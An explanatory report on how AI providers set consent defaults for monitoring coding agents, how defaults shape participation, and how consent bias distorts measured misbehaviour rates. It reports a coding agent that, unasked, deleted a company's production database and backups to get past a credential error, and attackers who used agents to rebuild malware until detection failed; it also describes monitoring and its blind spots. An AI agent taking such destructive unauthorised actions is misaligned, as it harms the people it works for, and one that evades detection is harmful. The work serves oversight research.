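# Consent defaults for safety monitoring of deployed AI agents and coding tools

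## What safety monitoring collects from a deployed agent and who can refuse it

Safety monitoring is when companies that provide AI agents and coding tools watch how people use them, to catch people who use an agent to do harm and agents that act against the wishes of the people they work for. A consent default is the rule for users who never state a preference about this monitoring. The provider may leave monitoring off until the user turns it on, leave it on until the user turns it off, or make it a condition of use. The choice affects privacy because the monitored material can include a company's source code and its employees' questions. It also affects safety because monitoring can't catch problems in sessions it doesn't cover.

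An AI agent is a large language model with access to tools, which are functions the model can call to read or change something outside itself. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 public tools by their direct effect: perception tools fetch data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change things, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Measured by downloads, action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and about 90% of the downloads, so coding tools are the typical case. Coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work on a developer's own machine while the model runs on remote servers.

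### The path of one session

When a developer asks a coding tool to repair a failing test, the software on the developer's machine combines the request with its standing instructions into a prompt and sends the prompt to the model. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the loop that follows. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as an instruction to read a file or run a shell command. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, often many times for one request. According to OpenAI, when the developer writes a second message, the tool also sends the earlier messages and tool calls.

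The model's server receives what the developer typed, along with any shell output and contents of files the agent read that enter the prompt. The edited code stays on the developer's machine, and the provider cannot directly see what that code does later.

Other data leaves the machine by separate routes. Anthropic's *Data usage* lists operational metrics from Claude Code (speed, reliability, patterns of use), which contain no code or file paths, and error reports, which go to an outside firm called Sentry. Before the tool fetches a web page, it also sends the site's hostname to Anthropic to be checked against a blocklist. The tool keeps a plain-text transcript on the developer's own disk for 30 days by default.

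Automated classifiers, programs that score text for signs of prohibited use, can act before the answer appears. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may hold back a response while it runs further checks on a user who is potentially violating its policies. The text starts to appear if the check passes; otherwise the request stops. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation. When repeated signs of suspicious cybersecurity activity pass a set threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access to the models concerned. It can limit the cut-off to one end user if the customer labels its requests with a separate identifier for each person; otherwise the whole organisation may lose access.

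After the model responds, the provider may log the exchange. OpenAI's guide to data controls for developers describes "abuse monitoring logs" that may hold prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. A person may then read some of this material. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that, by default, no employee can read conversations retained from the company's most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records every access.

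According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company usually deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. If its classifiers flag a session as a violation, it keeps the content for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. After a month, most of the remaining data is therefore material that classifiers flagged, which is a poor sample of ordinary use.

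### Misuse and misbehaviour

Misuse means a person using the agent to do harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that the company links to Russian espionage. The group built automated workflows, some of them on Claude Code, that set up phishing sites and managed its malware. When a security product detected the malware, agents modified and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations among the targets.

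Much of the evidence in a case like this is in the pattern across sessions. A single request to register a domain, or to rebuild a program that fails a scan, can look like ordinary technical work. The person using an account may also not be its owner. In another case from the same report, criminals used a stolen API key, the credential that links software to a paying customer's account, for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The owner's choice about monitoring would have applied to the criminals' sessions too.

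An agent misbehaves when it acts against the wishes or instructions of the person it works for. In April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and, without being asked to delete anything, deleted a storage volume to get past it. The volume held the live data and the backups. Jeremy Crane, the founder, put more of the blame on the cloud provider Railway, whose interface accepted the command without confirmation.

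The decisive evidence here is a single tool call and the instructions that preceded it. Without those instructions, the call looks like one any administrator might make to remove a volume. The transcript also helps determine what kind of failure occurred. Crane wrote that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative", but the OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task. The agent gave a fluent confession when Crane asked for an explanation, but this is weak evidence of the cause because the model composed it after the event.

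A monitor for misbehaviour needs the content of whole sessions, and it may need to work after they end. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system that OpenAI runs on its own staff's coding agents. It analyses tool use and the model's internal reasoning once a session is over, then passes suspicious cases to human reviewers. This requires keeping the session at least until the analysis is done.

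### Four permissions

Consent to monitoring involves at least four separate permissions: to check a request automatically while it is in progress, to keep the content afterwards, to let an employee read it, and to train models on it. A customer can refuse one of these and still be subject to another.

Automated checking is the hardest kind of monitoring to refuse. Some business customers have zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider does not keep their content after processing the request. OpenAI promises these customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its staff will not have their content to review, but its safety systems still evaluate each interaction. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under such agreements, even though it does not keep the content they evaluated.

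Even customers who refuse retention can have some data kept. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* states that the company may keep a ZDR customer's session for up to two years if it flags a policy violation. OpenAI keeps an uploaded image for manual review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, whatever exemption the customer holds.

An agent product may need to store content to work. OpenAI's API for hosted agents is not eligible for zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, its equivalent service is also ineligible, except for agents that customers host themselves, and transcripts persist until the customer deletes them. A customer can therefore keep its content out of a safety log while the provider still stores the same content for another reason.

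Providers that retain content do not always let people review it. Under one arrangement, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs and bars staff from reading it unless the law requires them to. Under another, called Safety Retention, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

Training is the permission users can most often withhold, although providers sometimes tie it to something else. On Anthropic's consumer plans, allowing training also extends data storage from 30 days to five years. Anthropic acknowledges that turning the setting off does not remove data from models it has already trained. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that even with the setting off, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review, including to train models for its safeguards team.

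### Consent regimes and who holds the switch

Five labels describe how a provider can ask for any of these permissions or choose not to ask. The examples come from the OpenAI and Anthropic terms described above.

| Regime | Meaning | Example | Who holds the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Monitoring is off until the user or customer turns it on | Training on data from OpenAI's API | The customer organisation |
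| Opt-out | Monitoring is on until the user or customer turns it off | Claude Code's operational metrics on Anthropic's own API | The user, or an administrator through shared settings |
| Mandatory monitoring | Monitoring is a condition of use, and the user cannot refuse it | Automated evaluation of requests under ZDR at OpenAI | The model provider |
| Approved exemption | The provider releases customers it has vetted from default monitoring | ZDR for Claude Code at Anthropic | The model provider |
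| Active choice | The user must answer yes or no before going on, and neither answer is preselected | Nearest case: Claude Code's request to upload a transcript to Anthropic | The user, unless the employer has disabled the request |

The last example is only an approximation. After a satisfaction survey, Claude Code may ask whether Anthropic can look at the session, and it offers "Yes", "No" and "Don't ask again". Nothing is sent from the user's machine in response to this request unless the user chooses "Yes", so ignoring it has the same effect as refusing. The user can refuse all future requests but has no option to agree to them in advance.

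Individual users often cannot decide whether their data is shared. Under the rules in Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program*, an administrator can enrol a company to share its Claude Code sessions for training. That decision applies to every member of the organisation, and Anthropic informs them of it. Employees can also lose a protection by accident. Anthropic warns that a company's zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement does not cover a developer who signs in with a personal account.

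Defaults and data handling also depend on where the employer buys access to the model. Claude Code's metrics are on by default through Anthropic's own API and generally off through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company is also the data processor, meaning it handles data on the customer's behalf, so the customer has to use that company's retention controls. The model provider can still set a condition that applies across clouds, as Anthropic has done by requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models.

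### OpenAI's API terms as a worked example

OpenAI's terms for its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, combine several of these regimes. Under the terms as of late 2026, OpenAI generates abuse monitoring logs by default and keeps them for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

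OpenAI therefore logs customer content by default, and customers cannot opt out on their own. Eligible customers must get OpenAI's prior approval and accept additional requirements before they can choose between two exemptions. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps customer content out of the logs, apart from rare cases involving images and files. Zero Data Retention does the same and also overrides the setting that makes the main API endpoints store responses for the customer's later use. Once OpenAI has approved an organisation, its settings page gains a data retention tab, where the customer can apply an exemption to the whole organisation or a single project.

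An approved customer takes on some of the monitoring work and becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies. Because the logs omit content, OpenAI is less able to tell how well the customer does this. Private Safety Processing, which runs automated checks on content in storage that the customer controls, is meant to partly make up for this. OpenAI can withdraw the exemption for particular models and customers, with written notice, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

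The exemptions are probably spread unevenly across customers. A company that wants OpenAI to store its data in a region outside the United States must first get approval for these monitoring controls. Gaps in the default logs may therefore reflect geography and legal obligations as much as any judgement about who is safe.

OpenAI logs API data for safety monitoring by default, but since March 2023 it has not trained its models on that data unless the customer opts in.

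That split implies that silence should count as agreement for one purpose and refusal for another. The purposes can be divided further. Finding a spy among millions of accounts, measuring how often agents delete things nobody asked them to delete, and improving a product require different data from different people. The open question is which default suits each purpose.

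## How a default changes the number of people who take part

A trial of consent for vaccine monitoring is probably the nearest thing to a direct test of consent defaults for safety monitoring. Researchers in South Australia wanted to link children's vaccination records to their hospital records to look for harmful reactions. *A randomised controlled trial to compare opt-in and opt-out parental consent* (Berry, Ryan and colleagues, 2011) describes how they asked for consent. Six weeks after giving birth, each mother received an explanation of the linkage and a randomly assigned reply form. Replying to the opt-in form meant agreeing to the linkage, while replying to the opt-out form meant refusing it. In the opt-in group, 21% of the 564 mothers consented, compared with 95.6% of the 565 in the opt-out group, according to de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023) in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent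 Procedures*.

Because the mothers were randomly assigned, the two groups are comparable, and we can estimate from these figures that about 21% would return a yes, about 4% would return a no, and the other 75% would return nothing. More generally, if *a* is the share of people who would actively agree and *r* is the share who would actively refuse, the consent rate is *a* under opt-in and 1 − *r* under opt-out. The difference, 1 − *a* − *r*, is the share who stay silent under both rules and whose participation therefore depends on the default. This calculation assumes that the form changes nobody's mind, which is not quite true.

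A rate of 21% is low even for opt-in, since the opt-in studies of health records that de Man and colleagues reviewed averaged 84%. A form that arrives six weeks after a birth is easy to forget, and how people are asked probably affects participation as much as whether the rule is opt-in or opt-out.

### Why people leave a setting alone

Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, give three explanations for why defaults influence people's choices: effort, implied advice and loss aversion. Each leads to a different prediction for a setting in a coding tool.

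Changing a setting takes effort, and so does deciding whether to change it. If people keep defaults because of this effort, a telemetry switch buried in a configuration file should keep more developers at the default than a question at first launch. Developers who work on several machines, and have to change the file on each, should be even less likely to do so. Governments have deliberately made opting out harder. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

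People may also read a default as a recommendation, so its effect should depend on how much they trust whoever chose it. Developers who trust a provider might leave monitoring on because they assume the company had a good reason for it, while those who distrust the provider might look for a way to turn it off. If monitoring is off by default, users could infer that the provider doesn't consider the data important.

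The last explanation is that people count gains and losses from the default, and give losses more weight. If an update turns monitoring on, someone who has used a coding tool for a year without sending transcripts would feel a loss of privacy, while someone who installs the tool a week later would see monitoring as part of how it works. The same default should therefore produce different participation rates among old and new users.

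In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the effects of these mechanisms using 58 comparisons of opt-in with opt-out. Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each mechanism. Defaults had larger effects where the design implied a recommendation or made the default look like the status quo. Ease of switching made no measurable difference, but few of the studies deliberately varied it, so this is only weak evidence that ease doesn't matter.

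*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had more influence on people who decided quickly, and little or none on people who took longer. A developer who meets a monitoring setting while installing a tool to fix something urgent will presumably decide quickly.

### Consent boxes and donor forms

In the best-known experiment on privacy defaults, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (*Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, 2002) asked 277 people who had just completed an online health survey whether they would accept invitations to more. Of those shown an empty box marked "Notify me about more health surveys", 48.2% agreed by ticking it. Of those shown an empty box marked "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", 96.3% agreed by leaving it empty.

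That comparison changes the wording along with the default, so the researchers gave other participants the same two boxes already ticked. Agreement was 73.8% with "Notify me" ticked and 69.2% with "Do NOT notify me" ticked. With the wording held fixed, changing the default changed agreement by 26 or 27 percentage points, a little over half of the 48-point gap.

A second experiment, with 235 people, replaced the box with "Yes" and "No" buttons and included a version with neither preselected. Participants had to answer to finish the survey. Under the positive wording, 88.5% of those with no default agreed, almost the same as under opt-out (89.2%) and far more than under opt-in (59.9%). But these people had just volunteered for a survey, and asking to invite them to another is a much smaller request than asking for access to an employer's source code.

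Johnson and Goldstein found a similar pattern for organ donation. They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be donors. When the default was not to be a donor, 42% chose to be one, compared with 82% when the default was to be a donor and 79% when there was no default and people had to choose. People could change the default with a single click, so physical effort can't explain much of the difference.

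Real donor registers show an even wider gap. In the European countries that Johnson and Goldstein compared, consent rates in the opt-in and opt-out groups did not overlap and were nearly 60 percentage points apart. The Netherlands, an opt-in country, sent out more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but its consent rate did not change. Actual donations differed much less. Opt-out countries had 16.4 donors per million people and opt-in countries had 14.1, after controlling for other national differences. Families can object and doctors can hesitate, so a registered donor often does not become an actual one. Monitoring has fewer such obstacles after consent. Once a setting is on, the tool normally sends the data automatically, so a change in the consent rate translates almost directly into a change in coverage, the share of sessions that are monitored.

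*Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) repeated both experiments with 1,920 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. The default still affected organ-donation choices, but the gap shrank from 40 points to 11. The study found no effect of the default on survey invitations.

| Decision | Opt-in | No default | Opt-out | Source |
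|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link a child's health records | 21% | Not tested | 95.6% | de Man and colleagues |
| Accept survey invitations, positive wording | 59.9% | 88.5% | 89.2% | Johnson and colleagues |
| The same, repeated in 2023 | 88.6% | 93.4% | 93.1% | Chandrashekar and colleagues |
| Become an organ donor | 42% | 79% | 82% | Johnson and Goldstein |
| The same, repeated in 2023 | 62.5% | 69.7% | 73.5% | Chandrashekar and colleagues |

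For survey invitations, the table gives only the results for the positive wording, under which a small default effect remained. Under the negative wording the pattern reversed, with 33.6% agreeing when refusal was preselected and 27.6% when agreement was preselected. Averaged over both wordings, the rates were practically equal, at 61.1% under opt-in and 60.5% under opt-out.

Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the original result may have been a false positive, since it was based on about 39 people per condition, or that attitudes to online surveys have changed. Another possibility is that people who answer surveys for money already know whether they want more of them, which would leave few undecided people for a default to influence.

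Agreement was 91.7% when the item read "Notify me" and 28.9% when it read "Do NOT notify me". Many people probably clicked "Yes" to mean "yes, notify me" and recorded the opposite of what they wanted. Developers can make the same mistake with any setting called something like "Disable telemetry", where "true" means no. Some of the answers a provider counts as informed consent or informed refusal may therefore be mistakes.

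### How large the effect is on average

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled the 58 comparisons and estimated an average effect of d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. For yes-or-no choices, opt-out defaults raised participation by about 27 percentage points on average.

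The effects varied widely around this average. Opt-out defaults significantly increased uptake in 46 of the comparisons, had no significant effect in 10, and significantly reduced uptake in 2. Almost all of the variation came from real differences between studies rather than chance. A rough calculation from the published interval gives a standard deviation of about 0.6 for the true effects, almost as large as the average. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices, possibly because people hold firmer views about the environment. If so, developers with firm views about telemetry would be less affected by defaults than shoppers.

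Published studies may also overstate the effect, because journals favour positive results and researchers leave disappointing ones unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this bias and concluded that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. They urge caution about that result, because such checks are unreliable when effects vary so much between studies.

The evidence for nudges in general is weaker. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or the financial incentives, and a default is one kind. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges and reported an average of d = 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) re-analysed the same data, correcting for publication bias, and reduced the average to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge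 interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections and got between −0.01 and 0.08. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) described a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies, in which the average nudge effect was indistinguishable from zero after correction.

It is less clear how much of this applies to defaults. They belong to the one category, changes to the structure of a decision, for which Maier and colleagues called the evidence undecided. Their corrected estimate for that category was 0.12, with an interval from zero to 0.43. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one.

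Szaszi and colleagues exempt defaults from their pessimism, but they cite the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so the exemption adds no independent support. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compared nudges in academic journals with 126 trials run by two American government teams. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 in the government trials. In the final version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication. But they excluded changes of default, which the government teams could rarely make. The study is therefore good evidence that published nudge effects are too high, but it provides little evidence of how much published default effects are overstated.

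Critics of the corrections object to averaging the studies at all. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, point out that the pooled data combine a cafeteria study in which people ate more pasta because the portions were larger with a study of text messages reminding teenagers to go to bed. They argue that the mean of such results doesn't predict the effect of any particular intervention. They also suggest that publication bias could make the literature understate rather than overstate the effects of defaults, if researchers don't bother to test effects that everyone considers obvious.

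Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the corrections assume true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, a curve centred near zero would mean that many negative results went unpublished. Those results may exist, but the data would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones. A method without the bell-curve assumption put the average at d = 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. That figure covers only positive results, so a company can't use it to estimate how often a default will fail.

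*A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* separately pooled 14 default effects and found d = 0.58, with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. The evidence is a reason to expect some effect from a one-click setting, but less than 27 points. The 11-point effect in the organ-donation replication is a more cautious guide because the researchers fixed their plan in advance and used a large sample. It is probably too low for a setting that many users never see, since everyone in that experiment was shown the question.

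### Defaults in working software

Studies of hospital record systems show how defaults affect professionals using software at work. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, covers nine changes of default, all of which shifted what clinicians ordered. In one hospital study, doctors ordered a platelet count after a blood transfusion for 7% of patients. The rate rose to 59.4% when the software preselected the test, then fell to 7.5% when the researchers switched the default back.

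The reversal makes this case convincing, because a training campaign or a change of staff would not have started and ended with the setting. It also suggests that expertise gives people only limited protection against the influence of a default. Still, a doctor ordering a test gives up nothing personal, and three of the studies in the review were at serious risk of bias. The result supports the idea that busy professionals leave software settings alone, but it doesn't show how many would consent to share code.

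A coding tool's consent rate would depend heavily on whom the provider counts. Suppose a tool has 1,000 users, shows 200 of them a request to share a transcript, and 60 say yes. The consent rate is 30% of those asked and 6% of all users. The 6% figure is closer to the share of users a monitor would cover. With an opt-out default, a report that 97% of users "accepted" monitoring could include many who never opened the settings page. To interpret either kind of rate, a reader needs to know how many people saw the choice, how many answered it, and whether an administrator had already answered for them.

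Asking people repeatedly may not weaken the effect of a default. *Reconsidering privacy choices* reports experiments in which repeated exposure strengthened the effect of defaults. Telling people explicitly whether they could reverse their decision also strengthened defaults that protected privacy, by up to 50%. A provider that turns sharing off by default and promises that users can change their minds could therefore get less data than it hoped the promise would bring.

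### What silence measures

A user who never saw a setting has not expressed a preference about it. The provider counts that user with people who read the explanation and approved if the system is opt-out, and with people who read it and objected if the system is opt-in. Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 69% of American internet users did not know how they had come to be on e-mail distribution lists. Their presence on those lists is poor evidence of what they wanted.

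The neutral conditions help estimate how the silent group would answer if they had to choose. In the original organ-donation experiment, 79% agreed to donate when there was no default. If that figure reflects what people wanted, opt-in recorded about 37 in every 100 people as non-donors against their wishes, while opt-out wrongly recorded about 3 in every 100 as donors. Johnson and Goldstein use this comparison to argue that the choice of default determines which mistake happens more often.

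The organ donation figures do not apply to monitoring, because most people approve of donation, and the share of developers who would approve of a company reading their sessions could be far lower. If 79% of developers would refuse when asked, the same reasoning would be an argument against an opt-out default. Some people also have no settled preference. When Virginia required people to make a choice about organ donation, more than 24% declined to state a preference.

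Telling people about a default is a further test of whether their silence means consent. If the effect depended on nobody noticing the default, disclosure should weaken it. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, disclosing a nudge makes no difference to people's susceptibility, but whether they already wanted the option it favours does. A provider that openly announces an opt-out therefore need not lose most of its participants. But disclosure at the moment of choice is a fairly weak test of consent, because people who know about a default might follow it to avoid effort or out of deference as easily as out of agreement.

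Following up with people later requires more effort from them. As part of the vaccine trial, Berry and colleagues telephoned every participating household to find out what the parents had meant by returning or not returning the form. This distinguishes a parent who didn't return an opt-out form because she was content from one who meant to refuse but forgot. A coding tool could do the same by showing a notice, some weeks after installation, that states what it has collected and prompts the user to confirm or change the setting.

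Even a confirmation at that point would not be independent of the original default. *The Effects of Nudges* reports that a single exposure to a default influenced later choices made without one, apparently because people's attitudes had shifted to fit their earlier behavior. The finding needs replication, but it means that a user who has had monitoring on for a month might approve of it partly because it was already on. A provider could check by assigning the starting default at random, telling both groups about it later, and requiring everyone to choose again. If the two groups then agreed to monitoring at the same rate, the default had mostly affected people who had not got round to deciding. If a gap remained, the default had changed what people wanted, and neither group's answer could serve as a neutral measure of consent.

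## How consent skews the measured rate of misbehaviour

A provider has to estimate how often its agent misbehaves from the sessions it can see. Two kinds of error affect the estimate. Random error comes from which sessions happen to be in the sample. If an agent misbehaves in 2.5% of sessions, a random thousand will contain 25 cases on average, but could easily contain 20 or 30. Quadrupling the number of sessions halves the random error in the estimated rate. Consent bias arises when agents misbehave more or less often for people who share their sessions than for people who don't. Collecting more sessions from the same kind of people does not reduce this bias.

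Consent bias is hard to notice in a large sample because the result looks precise. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, examined two 2021 surveys of American adults. One had about 250,000 responses a week and overestimated the share of people with a first Covid vaccination by 17 percentage points. The other had about 75,000 and was 14 points too high. Random error in samples of that size is well under one point.

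### A formula for the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the sample average minus the true average over all sessions. Here *f* is the share of sessions the provider observes, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which equals √(p(1 − p)) for a yes-or-no outcome with rate *p*. The correlation between taking part and the outcome is ρ. It is zero if misbehaving sessions are as likely as any others to be in the sample, and negative if they are less likely.

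The formula comes from assigning each session the value 1 if the provider observes it and 0 if not. The error equals the covariance between this value and the outcome, divided by *f*. That covariance is the correlation between the two multiplied by their standard deviations, which are √(f(1 − f)) and σ. The formula holds for any sample, random or not, provided the recorded outcomes are correct. A monitor that mislabels sessions adds a separate error.

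In a random sample from *N* sessions, ρ is typically around 1/√*N*, so it is very small when *N* is large. When people choose whether to take part, there is no reason to expect ρ to shrink as the number of users grows.

### A million sessions under two defaults

Suppose an agent handles a million sessions, a quarter of them for careful users, who give clear instructions and limit what the agent can access. Careful users also read settings, so they are more likely than others to change the default for monitoring, whether it is on or off. The figures below are invented.

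| | Share of sessions | Misbehaviour rate | Share observed under opt-in | Share observed under opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful users | 25% | 1% | 20% | 90% |
| Other users | 75% | 3% | 4% | 96% |
| All users | 100% | 2.5% | 8% | 94.5% |
| Rate the provider measures | | | 1.75% | 2.52% |

Under opt-in, the provider receives 50,000 sessions from careful users, with 500 cases of misbehaviour, and 30,000 from other users, with 900 cases. The measured rate is therefore 1,400 in 80,000, or 1.75%, while the true rate is 2.5%. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from 1.66% to 1.84%, well below the true rate. If the agent had handled only 10,000 sessions, the 800 opted-in ones would give the same 1.75%, but the interval would run from about 0.8% to 2.7% and include the true rate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which a larger biased sample makes us more confident in a wrong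 estimate.

Because misbehaviour is rare, the correlation behind this error (ρ) stays small however skewed the sample is. It is about −0.014, which most researchers would dismiss, but it would be only −0.047 even if every misbehaving session were missing from the sample.

Meng's effective sample size is the size of a random sample that would have the same typical error. It is roughly f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², which comes to about 430 for the 80,000 opted-in sessions. Because the formula uses the share of sessions observed and not their number, having more sessions at the same opt-in rate doesn't reduce the error. With ten million sessions and 800,000 opted in, the data would still be as accurate as about 430 random sessions.

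Under opt-out the measured rate is 0.02 points too high, and the 945,000 observed sessions give an estimate about as accurate as 300,000 random ones would. In this example, most of the improvement over opt-in comes from having few refusers. So few sessions are missing that the middle term of the formula falls from 3.4 to 0.24. The rest comes from the refusers being more typical, which reduces the correlation to 0.006, a little under half its size under opt-in.

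The direction of the bias depends on who opts in. If you swap the two opt-in rates, so that careful users share 4% of their sessions and others 20%, the provider measures 2.88% and overestimates how often its agent misbehaves. The provider cannot tell from the sample which case applies, because the sample contains no data on people who didn't take part. Meng could calculate ρ for the 2016 American presidential election only because officials later counted the votes, and there is no equivalent count for agent misbehaviour. For Trump voters, ρ was about −0.005. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of the electorate, give an estimate about as accurate as 400 random ones would.

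### Who consents in health research

Health researchers can sometimes compare people who consent with people who don't, because hospitals hold basic records on both. The review by de Man and colleagues covers 15 studies that sought permission to reuse medical records. Thirteen were opt-in, one was opt-out, and the vaccine trial by Berry and colleagues tested both. Consent rates in the 13 opt-in studies ran from 18.6% to 99%. The average rate was 56.5% for requests by post, 85.5% for spoken requests, and 90.3% for forms that patients filled in at registration or intake. The rate in the purely opt-out study was 96.8%.

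According to the review, people who opted in were more likely to be male, better educated, richer and healthier than the whole group the researchers had asked. The individual studies are less consistent, and only seven had a statistical comparison sound enough to count. Both of the opt-in studies that looked at education found that consenters were better educated, but only one of four found a difference by sex. Consenters were older in one study, younger in two and about the same age in three. Two of the four studies that reported on health found that people in worse health were less likely to consent.

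A breast cancer registry in New Zealand is the most useful comparison for agents. About 10% of 9,244 patients with invasive cancer did not consent to inclusion. Of these, 13% had metastatic disease (cancer that had spread to other parts of the body), compared with 3% of those who consented. On those figures, a registry limited to consenting patients would cover 90% of patients but miss about a third of the metastatic cases. Some of the patients who did not consent may never have received a form, and the registry's data did not distinguish them from those who refused.

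The evidence on opt-out is limited. Only 25 mothers opted out in the vaccine trial, and about 79 patients refused in the other opt-out study, so researchers could miss quite large differences between refusers and everyone else. The trial also didn't test whether its opt-in sample was more biased than its opt-out sample. A high consent rate still limits the error. If 4.4% of people are missing, a measured percentage can be off by at most 4.4 points. That error is small for something that happens half the time, but if something happens in 2.5% of sessions, the missing people could account for all of it.

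Defaults can also add more people from groups already overrepresented in a sample. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 Facebook users how much money they would want for sharing their data, and randomly varied the default and the range of prices on offer. The users who asked for the least were on average younger, poorer and less educated, and these traits also predicted a stronger response to how the choice was presented. The presentation that collected the most data could therefore make the sample less representative. Switching to the least biased presentation reduced bias by 46.5% on average and the amount of data collected by 7.7%.

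The same researchers found that this problem shrinks when participation is high, because only under-represented people are left to add. That favours an opt-out default that reaches 95% of users. A default that reaches half of them could give a less accurate rate than the volume of data suggests.

### SWE-chat as an opt-in sample of coding agents

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from 707 public repositories, the shared folders where developers keep a project's code. It includes only developers who installed a tool from the company Entire. The tool records their sessions with agents such as Claude Code and Codex and links them to commits, the saved versions of the project. Researchers already use the dataset to estimate how often agents misbehave, as in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, and leaving out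 developers who didn't install the tool could skew those estimates.

Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the developers in their dataset are early adopters of a new tool who work in public and agreed to have their sessions logged. The dataset does not include companies' private code, where agents might do worse because of undocumented old code, or better because of well-organised internal libraries. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, so a single company's habits visibly affect the averages.

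The dataset can also miss failed sessions, because the tool publishes a log only with a commit. If a developer gives up and throws away everything the agent wrote, that session never enters the dataset. The recorded sessions have an average success score of 73.2 out of 100, as rated by a language model. Nobody knows what share of all sessions is abandoned, but Baumann and colleagues calculated how far the average would fall if abandoned sessions counted as zero. It would be 65.9 if 10% of all sessions were abandoned, and 51.2 if 30% were.

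Abandoned sessions probably make misbehaviour look rarer than it is, since a developer whose agent has wrecked the project has good reason to discard the work. Publishing the logs probably has the same effect, because anyone about to work with customer data or production passwords would be sensible to turn public logging off, and an agent can do the most damage in those sessions. On the other hand, early adopters may give agents more freedom than a cautious company would. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer committed. SWE-chat more likely understates serious misbehaviour than overstates it, but for minor faults these effects could bias the rate in either direction.

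A provider's own records give a partial check on the dataset. The length of agents' turns in SWE-chat broadly matches what Anthropic found among its users, but Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, a much lower share than Anthropic reported. Selection, different definitions or different dates might explain the gap. Either way, a sample that is sound for one measure can still be misleading for another, because ρ differs between outcomes.

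Providers can also study far more sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, and *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, samples 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from 3.2 million users. Neither study required developers to install a separate logging tool. Provider records still have gaps where the provider has agreed not to keep a customer's content.

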